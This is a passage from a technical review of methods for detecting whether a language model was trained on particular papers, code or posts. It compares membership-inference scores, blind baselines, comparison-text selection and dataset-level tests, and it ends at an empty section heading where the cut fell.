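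LiRA's classifications of individual texts were also unreliable, and could change if the model was trained on the same data in a different order. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as the most likely members of one model's training data, 713 were members, compared with half of all texts in the collection. Hayes and colleagues then tried to get the model to reproduce these texts from their first 50 tokens. Even the easiest member to reproduce would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A text can therefore be detectable as training data even if the model has not memorized it verbatim.

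Repetition makes detection easier. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model twice on half of the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74. With another model, it rose from 0.57 after one pass through the data to 0.80 after ten. A well-known paper or notebook may be in the training data many times, and developers may repeat whole sources, as with Olmo 3's arXiv text. The scores may therefore work better on famous documents than the matched tests suggest, and worse on obscure ones.

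Two benchmarks from 2026 retest the scores that take little compute, with stricter controls. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a copy of each Pythia model saved partway through training. The members were texts the model had already been trained on, and the non-members were texts scheduled for later in training. Since the developers had shuffled the data beforehand, the two groups should not differ in any other way, and classifiers given only the text could not tell them apart. None of the scores had an AUC significantly above 0.5 on any model up to 2.8 billion parameters. On the largest of these models, with a cutoff that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members, average loss flagged 0.7% of members.

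In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) got somewhat better results on OLMo 2, whose developers published all its training data. They matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. Of the 15 methods that need no labelled examples, zlib did best, with an average AUC of 0.68, while Min-K%++ averaged 0.56. These averages include texts from mid-training, a later stage that uses selected high-quality data. Curated maths problems from that stage were much easier to detect than anything else. On the pretraining texts, which included academic papers and code, zlib averaged 0.59.

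The table gives AUCs for the largest model in each of these tests of the cheap scores. Duan and colleagues did not test Min-K%++.

| Test | Average loss | Zlib | Min-K% | Min-K%++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues, arXiv papers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.53 | – |
| Duan and colleagues, GitHub code | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | – |
| Wang and colleagues, mixed text from the Pile | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
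| Shi and colleagues, pretraining texts | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Shi and colleagues, mid-training texts | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.56 |

Some of the difference between the two 2026 benchmarks may come from model size, as OLMo 2 goes up to 32 billion parameters. Another possible reason is that Shi and colleagues discarded any non-member that shared 20% or more of its 13-token runs with the training data. Duan and colleagues had found that a similar filter made non-members easier to distinguish, raising the AUC for average loss on arXiv papers from 0.53 to 0.79. Shi and colleagues checked that a classifier could not separate the groups by their words alone, but this check does not measure how much a text overlaps with the training data. Their filter also removed every candidate non-member from arXiv, so they left arXiv out of the benchmark.

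A low loss or a good zlib score on a single passage from a paper is almost worthless as evidence that the model saw it in training. The results for code are better, but an AUC of 0.69 is still far too low to support a claim about one file. Weak signals can add up over many passages if the evaluator has suitable comparison texts. Zlib and average loss are sensible choices here because they are simple and no other score in the table consistently beats them.

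### Signals from inside the model

With access to the weights, an evaluator can also look for traces of memorization in a model's internal calculations, but the evidence for these methods is weaker than their reported scores suggest. He and colleagues validated *LogitTrace*, their layer-by-layer detector, only on maths problems with numerical answers. They compared older problems with newer ones, and also fine-tuned a model on problems that the detector had mostly called clean. The share it flagged rose from 2.2% to as much as 45.1%, but that took 32 passes over the problems, far more exposure than most documents get in pretraining. Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026), in *AttenMIA*, trained a classifier on attention patterns, which show how strongly a model links each token to earlier ones. They report AUCs of up to 0.997 on WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia texts, and about 0.94 on arXiv passages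 from MIMIR, a benchmark by Duan and colleagues. However, WikiMIA's members are older than its non-members, and Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, found that a classifier could tell them apart with about 86% accuracy without using the model. The MIMIR passages may have a similar problem, because average loss scored about 0.87 on MIMIR's maths texts, compared with 0.49 in the matched test by Duan and colleagues. Braun's own method reads a model's activations (the numbers it computes at each layer) and subtracts the separation that differences in the texts alone would produce. It found no sign of membership in matched GitHub and Wikipedia passages from the Pile. It also found none in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained on part of a commonsense reasoning test, even when the training data contained each question 50 times.

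## Choosing comparison texts the model has not seen

A suspect paper's score means little without scores for similar papers the model has never seen. In *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2025) measured a Pythia model's perplexity on the first 200 tokens of arXiv papers. Perplexity averaged 7.9 for papers in the training data and 8.0 for held-out papers, with a standard deviation of nearly 4 across individual papers. A paper with a perplexity of 5 is therefore probably just easy to predict.

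Comparison texts are known non-members that resemble the suspect text, and their scores show what an unseen text would get. If 2 of 200 comparison papers score as well as the suspect, the test's false-positive rate seems to be about 1%. That estimate depends on the comparison papers closely resembling the suspect. When Fu and colleagues took members from one kind of text and non-members from another, the AUC depended mostly on which kind was easier to predict. *WildTrace* (2026) reports a similar result for code. The AUC changed with the kind of text used as non-members, and the same score could separate two sets of texts even when the model had trained on neither.

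Detection methods also rely on assumptions about how models behave on seen and unseen text. Fu and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on detecting contamination and found eight such assumptions. Earlier research had shown that four of them can fail. Fu and colleagues retested one of those four and found that two others can also fail.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| A model gives seen texts a higher probability than unseen ones | Near chance on pretraining data |
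| It gives a seen text a much higher probability than a slightly altered copy | The alteration may introduce rarer words |
| It gives a seen text a much higher probability than a reference model does | Near chance in several tests |
| It can reproduce a text it has seen | Usually takes repeated exposure |
| Its continuations of a seen text vary less | Some answers, such as multiple choice, vary little anyway |
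| Given a dataset's name, it can produce entries from the dataset | Training may not link the name to the entries |
| It can fill in key details missing from a seen text | Not tested |
| It does worse when someone alters a task it has seen | Not tested |

These assumptions can still hold in some settings. Perplexity had an AUC of 0.99 on one medical dataset used for fine-tuning. On pretraining data, however, the 12 scores that Fu and colleagues tested were close to chance on average, for both arXiv papers and code.

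### Papers published after the training cutoff

Papers released after the model's training cutoff are the obvious comparison texts, since the model cannot have trained on them if the cutoff date is right. But they also cite newer work and use newer terms. A model gives a low probability to a term that hardly existed when it was trained, so a new paper can have a higher loss than an old one even if the model has seen neither.

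Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, measured how much such differences give away. They took eight datasets that researchers had used to test membership inference and tried to separate the members from the non-members without querying any model. A classifier of this kind is a blind baseline. They used four simple procedures:

- Extract every date in the text, and call the text a member if all the dates fall before a threshold.
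- Find the citation commands in a paper's LaTeX source and read the years in the citation keys, such as "smith2019" (an invented key). Call the paper a member if it cites nothing from after a chosen year.
- Count the words in each text, ignoring their order (a "bag of words"). Train a classifier on the counts for 80% of the texts and test it on the rest.
- For every run of one to five words, work out what share of members and what share of non-members contain it. Pick the runs with the highest ratio between these shares, and call any held-out text that contains one of them a member.

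The blind baselines beat the best published attack on all eight datasets. In the table, TPR is the true-positive rate at the stated false-positive rate.

| Dataset | Measure | Best attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal arXiv (passages from before July 2020 against August 2020) | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753, bag of words |
| Full arXiv papers, all earlier months against March 2023 | TPR at 1% | 5.9% | 10.6%, citation years |
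| Full arXiv papers, February against March 2023 | TPR at 1% | 2.5% | 2.7%, rare words |
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% | 43.2% | 94.7%, bag of words |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914, bag of words |
| Temporal Wikipedia | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799, rare words |
| Project Gutenberg books | TPR at 1% | 18.8% | 55.1%, rare strings |
| LAION-MI image captions | TPR at 1% | 2.5% | 8.9%, rare strings |

Some of the blind baselines beat the attacks by only tiny margins, but even a tie would be enough to undermine an attack. If a method that never queries the model does as well as the attack, the attack's success is no evidence that the model memorized anything.

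Citation years are so effective because a paper cannot cite work that doesn't exist yet. In the second arXiv test, the members included papers from many earlier years, while all the non-members dated from March 2023. Das and colleagues guessed that a paper was a member if it cited only work from before 2022. This identified 10.6% of the members with no false positives, since a paper written in March 2023 nearly always cites something recent.

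Even papers written one month apart can differ in ways that reveal their date. OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, and the computer vision conference ICCV had its submission deadline on March 8. Papers from that March were about 25 times as likely as papers from February to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy", a command from the conference's LaTeX template.

The two sets of texts can also differ in ways unrelated to their content. The Gutenberg dataset matched its books by original publication date, but the website had changed the text it puts at the front of each e-book, so that a link ending in ".htm", for example, now ended in ".html". An evaluator could easily create the same problem by taking the suspect papers from LaTeX source and the comparison papers from PDFs.

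Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, found the same flaw independently. Their bag-of-words classifier had an AUC of 0.69 on full arXiv papers, and the years in citations were among its most useful words. On abstracts, which rarely contain dates, it still had an AUC of 0.60, using words such as "training" and "github" that had become more common. Deleting the dates from a paper therefore does not fix the flaw.

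Researchers have kept using datasets with this problem. Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025), in *FiMMIA*, ran blind baselines on newer datasets, including an updated version of WikiMIA, where the blind baseline had an AUC of 0.999 and the best attack had 0.998. *Calibrating Post-Training Feature Shifts for LLM Data Contamination Detection* (2026) still evaluates its detector on WikiMIA, BookMIA and ArXivTection, an arXiv collection that also uses newer papers as non-members. A high score on any of these datasets is a poor reason to choose a detector.

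A mismatch between members and non-members can hide memorization as well as make it appear where there is none. Shi and colleagues made a second version of their benchmark in which they no longer matched the two groups. On mathematical web pages, this raised the AUC of average loss by 0.29 but lowered the AUC of zlib by 0.31. The largest change for any method was 0.42. An evaluator therefore can't correct for a poor comparison set by subtracting a fixed amount from the result.

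### The argument that membership inference cannot prove training

Das, Zhang and Tramèr went further in a paper with Gautam Kamath. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, consider an author who wants to convince a judge that a company trained a model on the author's work. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The author has to show that the model's behaviour on the text would be very unlikely if the model had not trained on it. This requires a test with a low false-positive rate.
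2. For a particular text, the false-positive rate is a probability over models. It is the share of models, trained in the same way but without the text, that the test would still flag.
3. An outsider cannot train such models. The data and the full procedure are secret, and the cost would be prohibitive anyway.
4. Evaluators therefore keep the one model they have and vary the text, counting how often the test flags comparison texts. This measures something else.
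5. The count would give a sound rate if someone had picked the suspect text at random from the same pool as the comparison texts, and if publishing it had not affected the rest of the training data. Ordinary documents do not meet these conditions.

An example shows why the fourth step matters. Suppose a model that has not trained on a certain paper is equally likely to give it a loss of 0 or 1, depending on chance in the training run. Every other unseen paper gets a loss of 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 will wrongly flag the first paper in half of training runs, but the false-positive rate estimated from the other papers will be zero.

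An author can create comparison texts by writing 100 versions of a sentence and publishing one at random. If the model has not trained on any of them and the choice has not influenced it in any other way, the published version has at most a 1% chance of getting the lowest loss. With N versions, its chance of ranking among the lowest k is at most k/N, regardless of how the model behaves. Random strings planted in a document before publication allow this test, but a benchmark built from existing papers does not contain such strings.

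The requirement that publication has no side effects is harder to meet. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and was as likely to choose "Leo Osborne" as "Harry Potter". A model that has not trained on the books will still assign the published version a higher probability, because it has trained on encyclopedia entries, reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter. Similarly, if the SharpZO method had another name in an early draft, a model trained on later papers would have seen only the published name.

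Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, partly address the mismatch by treating it as medical researchers treat a study in which patients chose their own treatment. A classifier first estimates, from the text alone, the probability π that a document is a member. Each non-member then gets a weight of π/(1 − π). A non-member that looks like a member, with π = 0.8, gets a weight of 4, while one with π = 0.2 gets a weight of 0.25. The weighted non-members should then resemble the members.

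To test this, Even and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration. When they used titles from the second Trump administration as non-members, average loss had an AUC above 0.95. Weighting lowered the AUC to about 0.6, close to the result with unseen Biden titles. With a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, weighting removed most of the apparent signal on arXiv papers and GitHub code.

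The correction needs non-members that resemble every kind of member. If all the comparison papers are from 2026, none of them will look like a 2015 paper, and weighting can't fix that. The correction also estimates an average over a population, so it doesn't answer the objection about a single document. It is more useful for testing whether a model memorized a benchmark's papers in general than whether the model trained on a particular one.

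A benchmark evaluator can also reply that a false positive may mean dropping a valid task, which is much less harmful than wrongly accusing a company in court. The Harry Potter problem also matters less here, because second-hand accounts can inflate a benchmark score too. Zhang and colleagues themselves accept membership inference as a way to pick candidates for more demanding checks. Evaluators can reasonably use it that way, but with a mismatched comparison set, they would still check the wrong documents.

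### Options for papers, repositories and Kaggle posts

No source of comparison texts is free of bias, and the best choice depends on the document.

| Comparison texts | Most useful for | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from just after the cutoff | Papers from just before it | New topics; the developer may have collected its papers earlier |
| Unpublished drafts | A paper or post whose authors will help | The final version is more polished, and others have quoted it |
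| Private repositories | Code | Different libraries, style and documentation |
| Paraphrases | Short texts, such as Kaggle posts | New wording may be easier or harder to predict |
| Synthetic text | Large collections | Machine-written text can be easy to recognize |

Papers from the month after the cutoff are a good comparison for a paper from the month before it. More than 10,000 papers appear on arXiv every month, so there are plenty to choose from. In their 2024 review, Meeus and colleagues compared papers from February and March 2023, on either side of the cutoff for the OpenLLaMA model. Their blind AUC fell to 0.53, and the membership tests they tried on the model were also close to chance.

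Zhang and colleagues point out that such a result could be misleading. The stated cutoff may be wrong, or the developer may have downloaded its arXiv papers months earlier, in which case the February papers were never in the training data. Very recent papers have also had little time to spread online, so a model is less likely to have memorized them. A negative result for February's papers is therefore weak evidence about whether the model memorized a famous paper from 2020. The method also doesn't help with most benchmark papers. PaperBench uses papers from a 2024 conference, so for a model with a 2026 cutoff, the comparison papers would be about two years newer.

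A paper's draft covers the same topic as the final version, but the final version usually reads better and may be easier to predict for that reason alone. This bias, like the effect of later quotations, makes an unseen paper look as if it was in the training data. Drafts are most useful when they differ from the published paper in arbitrary details, such as the order of two equivalent items, and least useful when the authors rewrote the text for clarity.

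A public crawl cannot have included private repositories. But a company's internal code may depend on libraries that the model has never seen, which would raise its loss and make any public repository look familiar by comparison. Research code that a lab has not yet released is a closer match for a paper's repository. If the model's developer has disclosed how it filtered its code, public files that narrowly failed the filter could also serve as comparison texts. The filter for OLMo 2's code data required at least two GitHub stars and limited repetitive text. Shi and colleagues used files that narrowly failed these criteria as non-members and files that narrowly passed as members.

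Public code needs a further check for copies, because a comparison file may already be in the training data under another name. Removing those copies can create a new mismatch. On a random sample of GitHub files from the Pile, Meeus and colleagues' bag-of-words classifier had an AUC of 0.51. The AUC rose to 0.68 on a version that excluded non-members sharing more than 80% of their 13-token runs with the training data, and to 0.86 with a stricter filter. The files left after such filtering tend to be unusual, which may partly explain why zlib did so well on GitHub code in the tests by Duan and colleagues, who built the filtered versions.

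For a winner's post on Kaggle, the closest natural match is a post by a similarly ranked entrant in a competition that ended after the model's training cutoff. It will describe a different dataset and probably newer models and libraries. A paraphrase of the original post keeps the subject but changes how predictable the wording is. Replacing words with rarer synonyms lowers a text's probability whether or not the model has seen the original, which can cause a false positive. A paraphrase written by a language model may be smoother than the original and therefore more probable, which can cause a false negative.

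Paraphrases can also be too similar to the original. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership tests often flag examples that were not in the training data but closely resemble ones that were. If the model trained on the post, the paraphrase may therefore score close to the original, and the test may miss the contamination.

One form of dataset inference uses synthetic text for comparison, but generating text that matches the real text takes a lot of data. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, trained a generator on samples of 2,000 documents. Classifiers given only the text could distinguish its output from real text with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.90. With a generator trained on nearly the full collections, the AUCs fell to between 0.51 and 0.57. A set of 75 Kaggle competitions or 20 papers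 is far too small to train such a generator.

A benchmark's own test questions can also be unreliable comparison texts for its training questions. Zarzecki and colleagues used them this way for two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, and dataset inference wrongly indicated that three OLMo 2 models had trained on the training questions of both. The training and test questions in each benchmark may have differed slightly in difficulty or style.

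### Checking the comparison set first

Before querying the model at all, an evaluator should find out whether a blind baseline can separate the suspects from the comparison texts:

1. Put both groups in the same form. Use the same file type, conversion tool and passage length, and remove website headers and licence notices.
2. Train a bag-of-words classifier on 80% of the texts and test it on the other 20%. Repeat this with a different fifth held out each time, until every text has had a turn. Meeus and colleagues used a random forest (a large set of simple decision trees) and counted only words that appeared in at least 5% of the training documents.
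3. Try the date, citation-year and rare-word procedures too. Look at the true-positive rate at 1% false positives as well as the AUC.
4. If any of these beats chance, discard the comparison set and build a better one.

The check is unreliable when the groups are small. With 75 texts in each group, a classifier that has learned nothing will have an AUC between about 0.41 and 0.59 in 95% of cases. With 1,000 in each, the range is about 0.47 to 0.53. An evaluator with only a few suspected texts can therefore run the check on larger stand-in groups, such as 1,000 other papers from the same conference and 1,000 from the month that supplied the comparison papers. This is also the only sensible way to check the comparison set for a single paper, because a classifier trained on passages from one paper would learn to recognize its topic.

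Discarding the set is better than keeping it and requiring the membership test to beat the blind baseline. If the blind baseline is nearly perfect, as on WikiMIA, no test can beat it by much, and the evaluator might wrongly conclude that the model memorized nothing.

Closer matching usually produces a better set. In the benchmark by Shi and colleagues, it brought the blind AUC within 0.02 of 0.5 for every kind of text. They could choose their members freely, but the suspects in a benchmark are fixed, so an evaluator has to match them by choosing from a large supply of comparison texts.

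A blind AUC near 0.5 does not guarantee a good match, since a more powerful classifier might still find a difference. The February and March papers had a blind AUC of only 0.53, yet Das and colleagues could identify 2.7% of the members at a false-positive rate of 1%, when guessing would identify 1%. A second check is to score both sets of texts with an older model whose training ended before any of the suspect papers existed, so it cannot have memorized them. If its scores still separate the suspect papers from the comparison texts, the difference must come from the texts themselves.

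## Judging whole papers, repositories and collections

A passage of a few hundred words provides very little evidence of whether a model was trained on it, so an evaluator has to combine the scores of many passages into one judgment. How much this helps depends mainly on whether the passages come from one document or many.

### Turning passage scores into a verdict

The usual procedure has three steps:

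1. Split the suspect document into passages of equal length, and do the same with the comparison documents.
2. Score every passage, for example by its loss minus the loss of a reference model.
3. Combine the scores into one number per document, and see how many comparison documents have an equally extreme number.

The simplest way to combine the scores is to average them or to calculate the share of passages that pass a cutoff. Both can miss a paper if the model has memorized only its results table. A classifier can instead use features of the whole distribution, such as the number of tokens with a probability below 1%, but it has to be trained on known members and non-members. A statistical test compares the scores of the document's passages with those of passages from comparison texts. The Mann-Whitney U test is safer than the t-test when there are few passages or some scores are extreme,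 because it compares ranks rather than averages.

### Why length helps less than expected

Suppose training on a document shifts the score of each passage by 0.05 standard deviations on average. If the scores are normally distributed, a shift of *d* standard deviations gives an AUC of Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The AUC for a single passage is then 0.51.

Averaging scores over *n* independent passages keeps the shift the same but divides the spread by √n. With 100 passages, the spread falls to a tenth, so a shift of 0.05 standard deviations per passage becomes 0.5 for the whole document, and the AUC is about 0.64.

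But passages from one paper aren't independent. They share authors, notation and a topic, so if one is easy to predict, the others probably are too. If the scores of any two passages have a correlation of ρ, the average of n scores has a standard deviation of √((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n). With 100 passages and a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.33, about the same as for nine independent passages, whereas 100 independent passages would give 0.1. The document-level shift is then 0.05/0.33, or about 0.15, and the AUC is about 0.54.

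| Passages | Shift if independent | AUC | Shift with a correlation of 0.1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 1.58 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.54 |

Adding text from the same paper soon stops improving detection, but adding papers continues to improve it because the scores of different papers are closer to independent. If 100 papers each have a shift of 0.15, the whole collection has a shift of about 1.5 and an AUC of about 0.86.

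Correlation can also cause false accusations. In the example, the average score of an unseen paper varies 3.3 times as much as a t-test on 100 independent passages would assume. A test meant to have a false-positive rate of 5% would wrongly flag about 31% of unseen papers when comparing each with a large pool of other passages. To avoid this, an evaluator should compare whole papers instead of passages, giving each of, say, 200 comparison papers one score and checking where the suspect paper ranks among them.

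### Early results on arXiv papers

Meeus, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Did the Neurons Read your Book?*, trained a classifier on the distribution of token probabilities. They tested it on OpenLLaMA-7B, using 1,000 arXiv papers from the model's training data and 1,000 that appeared later. They divided each token's probability by how common the token was, since a model gives "the" a high probability in almost any document. The best version also used the gap between the true token's probability and that of the model's top choice. They then sorted each paper's values into a 1,000-bin histogram and classified it with a random forest.

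The classifier had an AUC of 0.678 and identified 5.9% of the members at a false-positive rate of 1%. Averaging passage scores, or counting the passages that passed a cutoff, gave an AUC of at most 0.57, so the detailed distribution of scores seemed to contain much more evidence than the average. However, the non-members were all newer than the members, and a blind baseline later did about as well on the same collection. Meeus and colleagues added a footnote to their paper to say that differences between the two groups might explain the result.

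In their 2024 review, Meeus and colleagues repeated the test on better-matched papers. They took 1,000 arXiv papers from the training portion of the Pile and 1,000 from its test portion, and cut the first 5,000 words of each into 25 passages. The histogram classifier's AUC was only 0.513 with a Pythia model of 6.9 billion parameters, and the same for OpenLLaMA-7B on papers from just before and just after the training cutoff. Across all the methods they tried, document-level AUCs ranged from 0.485 to 0.554 on the Pile and from 0.487 to 0.522 around the cutoff.

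The extra passages also added little in these results. On the Pile, the best score used a reference model and had an AUC of 0.537 for single passages and 0.554 for whole documents. Each document's score was the share of its passages that passed a cutoff. With 25 independent passages, this method should have raised the AUC to about 0.64.

In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) got a more encouraging result on arXiv papers from the Pile. They calculated ten scores for each passage, including perplexity, zlib and several versions of Min-K%, and combined them into one using a linear model trained on 1,000 known members and 1,000 known non-members. They then compared the scores of each document's passages with those of passages from known non-members, using a U-test for single documents and a t-test for collections.

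| Model and text | AUC, one document | AUC, collection of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B, arXiv papers | 0.697 | 0.943 |
| Pythia 2.8B, arXiv papers | 0.523 | 0.718 |
| Pythia 6.9B, GitHub | 0.491 | 0.497 |

Puerto and colleagues' results may differ from the 2024 review's partly because they used whole papers and longer passages. The review also tested a version of Pythia trained on deduplicated data, which would leave less repetition to detect. The sharp drop on the smaller model suggests the method can't be relied on for a new model.

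The collection results are also less certain than they look. The Pile has only about 4,800 held-out arXiv papers, so the 1,000 collections that Puerto and colleagues built shared many of the same papers. If the available non-members are by chance slightly harder to predict than the members, pooling 500 of them magnifies that difference along with any real signal. On Hacker News forum posts, the AUC for collections averaged 0.709 across five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.34.

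### A controlled experiment on OLMo 2

An experiment published in October 2026 gives the clearest evidence on single papers, because chance alone decided which documents the model trained on. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, used OLMo 2 1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. They could reconstruct the exact order in which the model had seen its training data, which allowed the following design:

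1. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts. In most pairs, the two documents came from the same source and were similar in length and predictability.
2. A coin flip decided which document in each pair to insert into the training data and which to hold out.
3. They reran the model's mid-training stage of 50 billion tokens, putting the inserted documents in place of about 0.2% of the original chunks of text.
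4. They compared the result with the institute's original run, which had seen the same data in the same order except for those chunks. This twin shows how the model would have scored each document without the insertions.

Before training, the researchers searched 8.3 terabytes of the model's earlier data and removed candidates that shared 40 or more consecutive words with that data. The main results come from 4,832 pairs of documents in which the model trained on one of the two exactly once.

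After the model trained once on an inserted document, the document's log-probability rose by an average of 0.0221 per token more than its partner's, which corresponds to token probabilities about 2% higher. The inserted document had the larger rise in 85.4% of pairs. But the difference varied widely between pairs (standard deviation 0.0309), so the scores of members and non-members overlapped heavily.

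The table shows how much the results depended on the reference model. The last column gives the number of matched pairs that a test with a 5% false-positive rate needed for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection.

| Reference model | AUC, one document | Members found at 1% false positives | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (average loss) | 0.519 | 1.4% | – |
| The model before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
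| Same data in a different order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| The twin | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |

Banaei and colleagues also tried to identify individual members while keeping the false-discovery rate at 5%, meaning that on average at most 5% of the documents they named should be non-members. With the twin as a reference, subtracting the two models' log-probabilities identified only about 4 of 1,982 arXiv papers. Dividing this difference by its standard error, so that documents with noisy scores count for less, raised the number to 48, or 2.4%. Half of the papers in the pool were members. When members made up 5% of the pool or less, the method couldn't identify any. An evaluator outside such an experiment would probably do worse, because they wouldn't have a twin of the model.

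Longer papers were not much easier to identify, as the arithmetic above would suggest. Among papers of at least 4,096 tokens, the AUC rose from 0.587 with the first 16 tokens to 0.726 with the first 4,096, and scoring the rest of the paper added only 0.003. Random variation between tokens, which averages out over more text, accounted for 9% of the variance in the arXiv results. Most of the rest came from differences between documents.

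Repetition helped detection much more than length did. The average effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies of the paper in the training data. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the share of papers detected rose from 6% with one copy to 14% with two, 41% with four and 79% with eight. These percentages are rough, because each is based on only about 100 pairs.

The effect also depended on the text's format. Banaei and colleagues trained the model on the LaTeX text of some papers, then scored both the LaTeX and the PDF text. The effect on the PDF text was 35% as large as on the LaTeX, with a wide margin of error (10 to 53%). An evaluator who has only the PDF could miss most of the signal.

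These results come from one small model and one stage of training. Papers from earlier in pretraining would have been followed by much more training, during which the model could forget them. In the experiment, documents inserted in the first 4,000 of the 23,852 updates had lost at least 79% of their peak effect by the end. Later documents faded less but started with a smaller effect, because the model was learning more slowly by then.

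### Pooling papers, and the danger of a mismatch

The number of pairs needed depends on the average difference divided by its standard deviation. With the twin as the reference, this ratio was 0.71, so a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power needs ((1.645 + 0.842)/0.71)² = 12.3, rounded up to 13 pairs. With the model from before mid-training as the reference, the ratio fell to 0.27. At that ratio, a collection of 20 papers, the size of PaperBench, would have only about a one in three chance of being detected, and a collection of 75 documents, one for each competition in MLE-bench, would have about a three in four chance.

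These estimates assume that each suspect document has a well-matched partner. Without one, a model's general improvement on similar documents could be mistaken for the effect of training on the suspect document. In the experiment, arXiv papers made up 90% of the inserted text, and the model became better at predicting arXiv papers in general. Its predictions of papers it had never trained on improved by 0.0421 per token relative to the twin, almost twice the additional 0.0232 from training on a particular paper.

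Banaei and colleagues then compared collections of 13 held-out arXiv papers with held-out StackExchange posts. The test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Larger collections would make this error more likely, because pooling averages out random variation but not a difference between kinds of text.

### Dataset inference

Dataset inference applies the same idea to a whole collection without needing matched pairs. Pratyush Maini and colleagues developed the language-model version in 2024. As Zarzecki and colleagues describe it, an evaluator takes these steps:

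1. Collect a suspect set and a set of texts that the model has definitely not seen.
2. Calculate several membership scores for every text in both sets.
3. Use part of each set to learn which combination of scores best separates the two.
4. Apply that combination to the remaining texts, and run a one-sided t-test to see whether the suspect set looks more like training data. A p-value below 0.1 counts as a detection.

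Splitting the data prevents misleading results from a combination that fits only the texts used to choose it. But the two sets must still be identically distributed, as if one collection of documents had been randomly divided in two.

This condition is hard to meet for a benchmark. The suspect papers were all published and selected by certain criteria, and nobody set aside a random half of them before the model was trained. The required sample size is another obstacle. In their standard configuration, Zarzecki and colleagues used 250 texts from each set to learn the combination and at least 1,000 for the final test. Cutting 20 papers into 1,000 passages would reach that number, but the t-test would treat the passages as independent when they are correlated.

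In their June 2026 study, Zarzecki and colleagues tested dataset inference and two alternatives on 25 models. Only 201 of the 335 results with a known answer were correct. Dataset inference did well when it had a genuine random split. With 2,000 documents from each of four parts of the Pile, it was right in 28 of 32 cases, and all four errors were failures to detect training on web pages.

It did much worse on ordinary benchmarks. In the tests on OLMo 2, where it wrongly flagged the MMLU and DROP training questions, it was right in 12 of 18 cases, while always answering "not in the training data" would have been right in 15. It also failed to detect that seven medical models had trained on questions from a medical exam, MedQA-USMLE, so an evaluator can't assume that its errors will all be false positives.

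The version that creates synthetic comparison texts tries to correct for mismatches. It trains one classifier on the text alone and another on the text plus the model's scores, then tests whether the scores improve the separation. With 2,000 documents from each part of the Pile, this method was right in 12 of 32 cases, and it wrongly flagged held-out Hacker News posts for all four models tested. It was right in 23 of 32 cases when the generator was trained on nearly all the available text, but a benchmark is usually too small for that.

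### Using other texts from the collection as context

CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context, doesn't need a separate set of comparison texts. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, start from the observation that examples in a prompt usually help a model predict similar texts. If the model already knows the collection, the examples should add little and may disrupt its memory of the text. The test works as follows:

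1. Measure the average log-probability of a text on its own.
2. Put another text from the same collection in front of it and measure again.
3. Repeat this for every text in the collection.
4. Calculate the share of texts whose log-probability fell. This is the contamination score.

If the score falls for 85 of 100 texts, for example, the contamination score is 85%. Zawalski and colleagues treat anything above 80% as a warning sign and report stable results with as few as 100 texts. With PaperBench's 20 papers, a score of 80% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

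CoDeC separated datasets that models had trained on from datasets they hadn't with an AUC of 99.9%, while zlib reached 89.6%. But the unseen datasets were newer and included benchmarks, news and websites, whereas the training datasets were mostly standard parts of large corpora. CoDeC's high AUC may therefore partly reflect how familiar the models were with those kinds of text. Zawalski and colleagues say that a high score doesn't prove that a dataset was in the training data, because training on closely related data can also produce a high score. When they trained a model further on some MMLU questions, MMLU questions it had not seen also got high scores.

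Zarzecki and colleagues found this problem on the Pile too, where CoDeC flagged both the training portion and the held-out portion in all 16 cases. A high CoDeC score on a replication benchmark could just mean that the model was trained on many machine learning papers. It is more informative to compare several models' scores on the same benchmark and look for an unusually high one, although training on related material could also cause that.

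### Repositories and competition solutions

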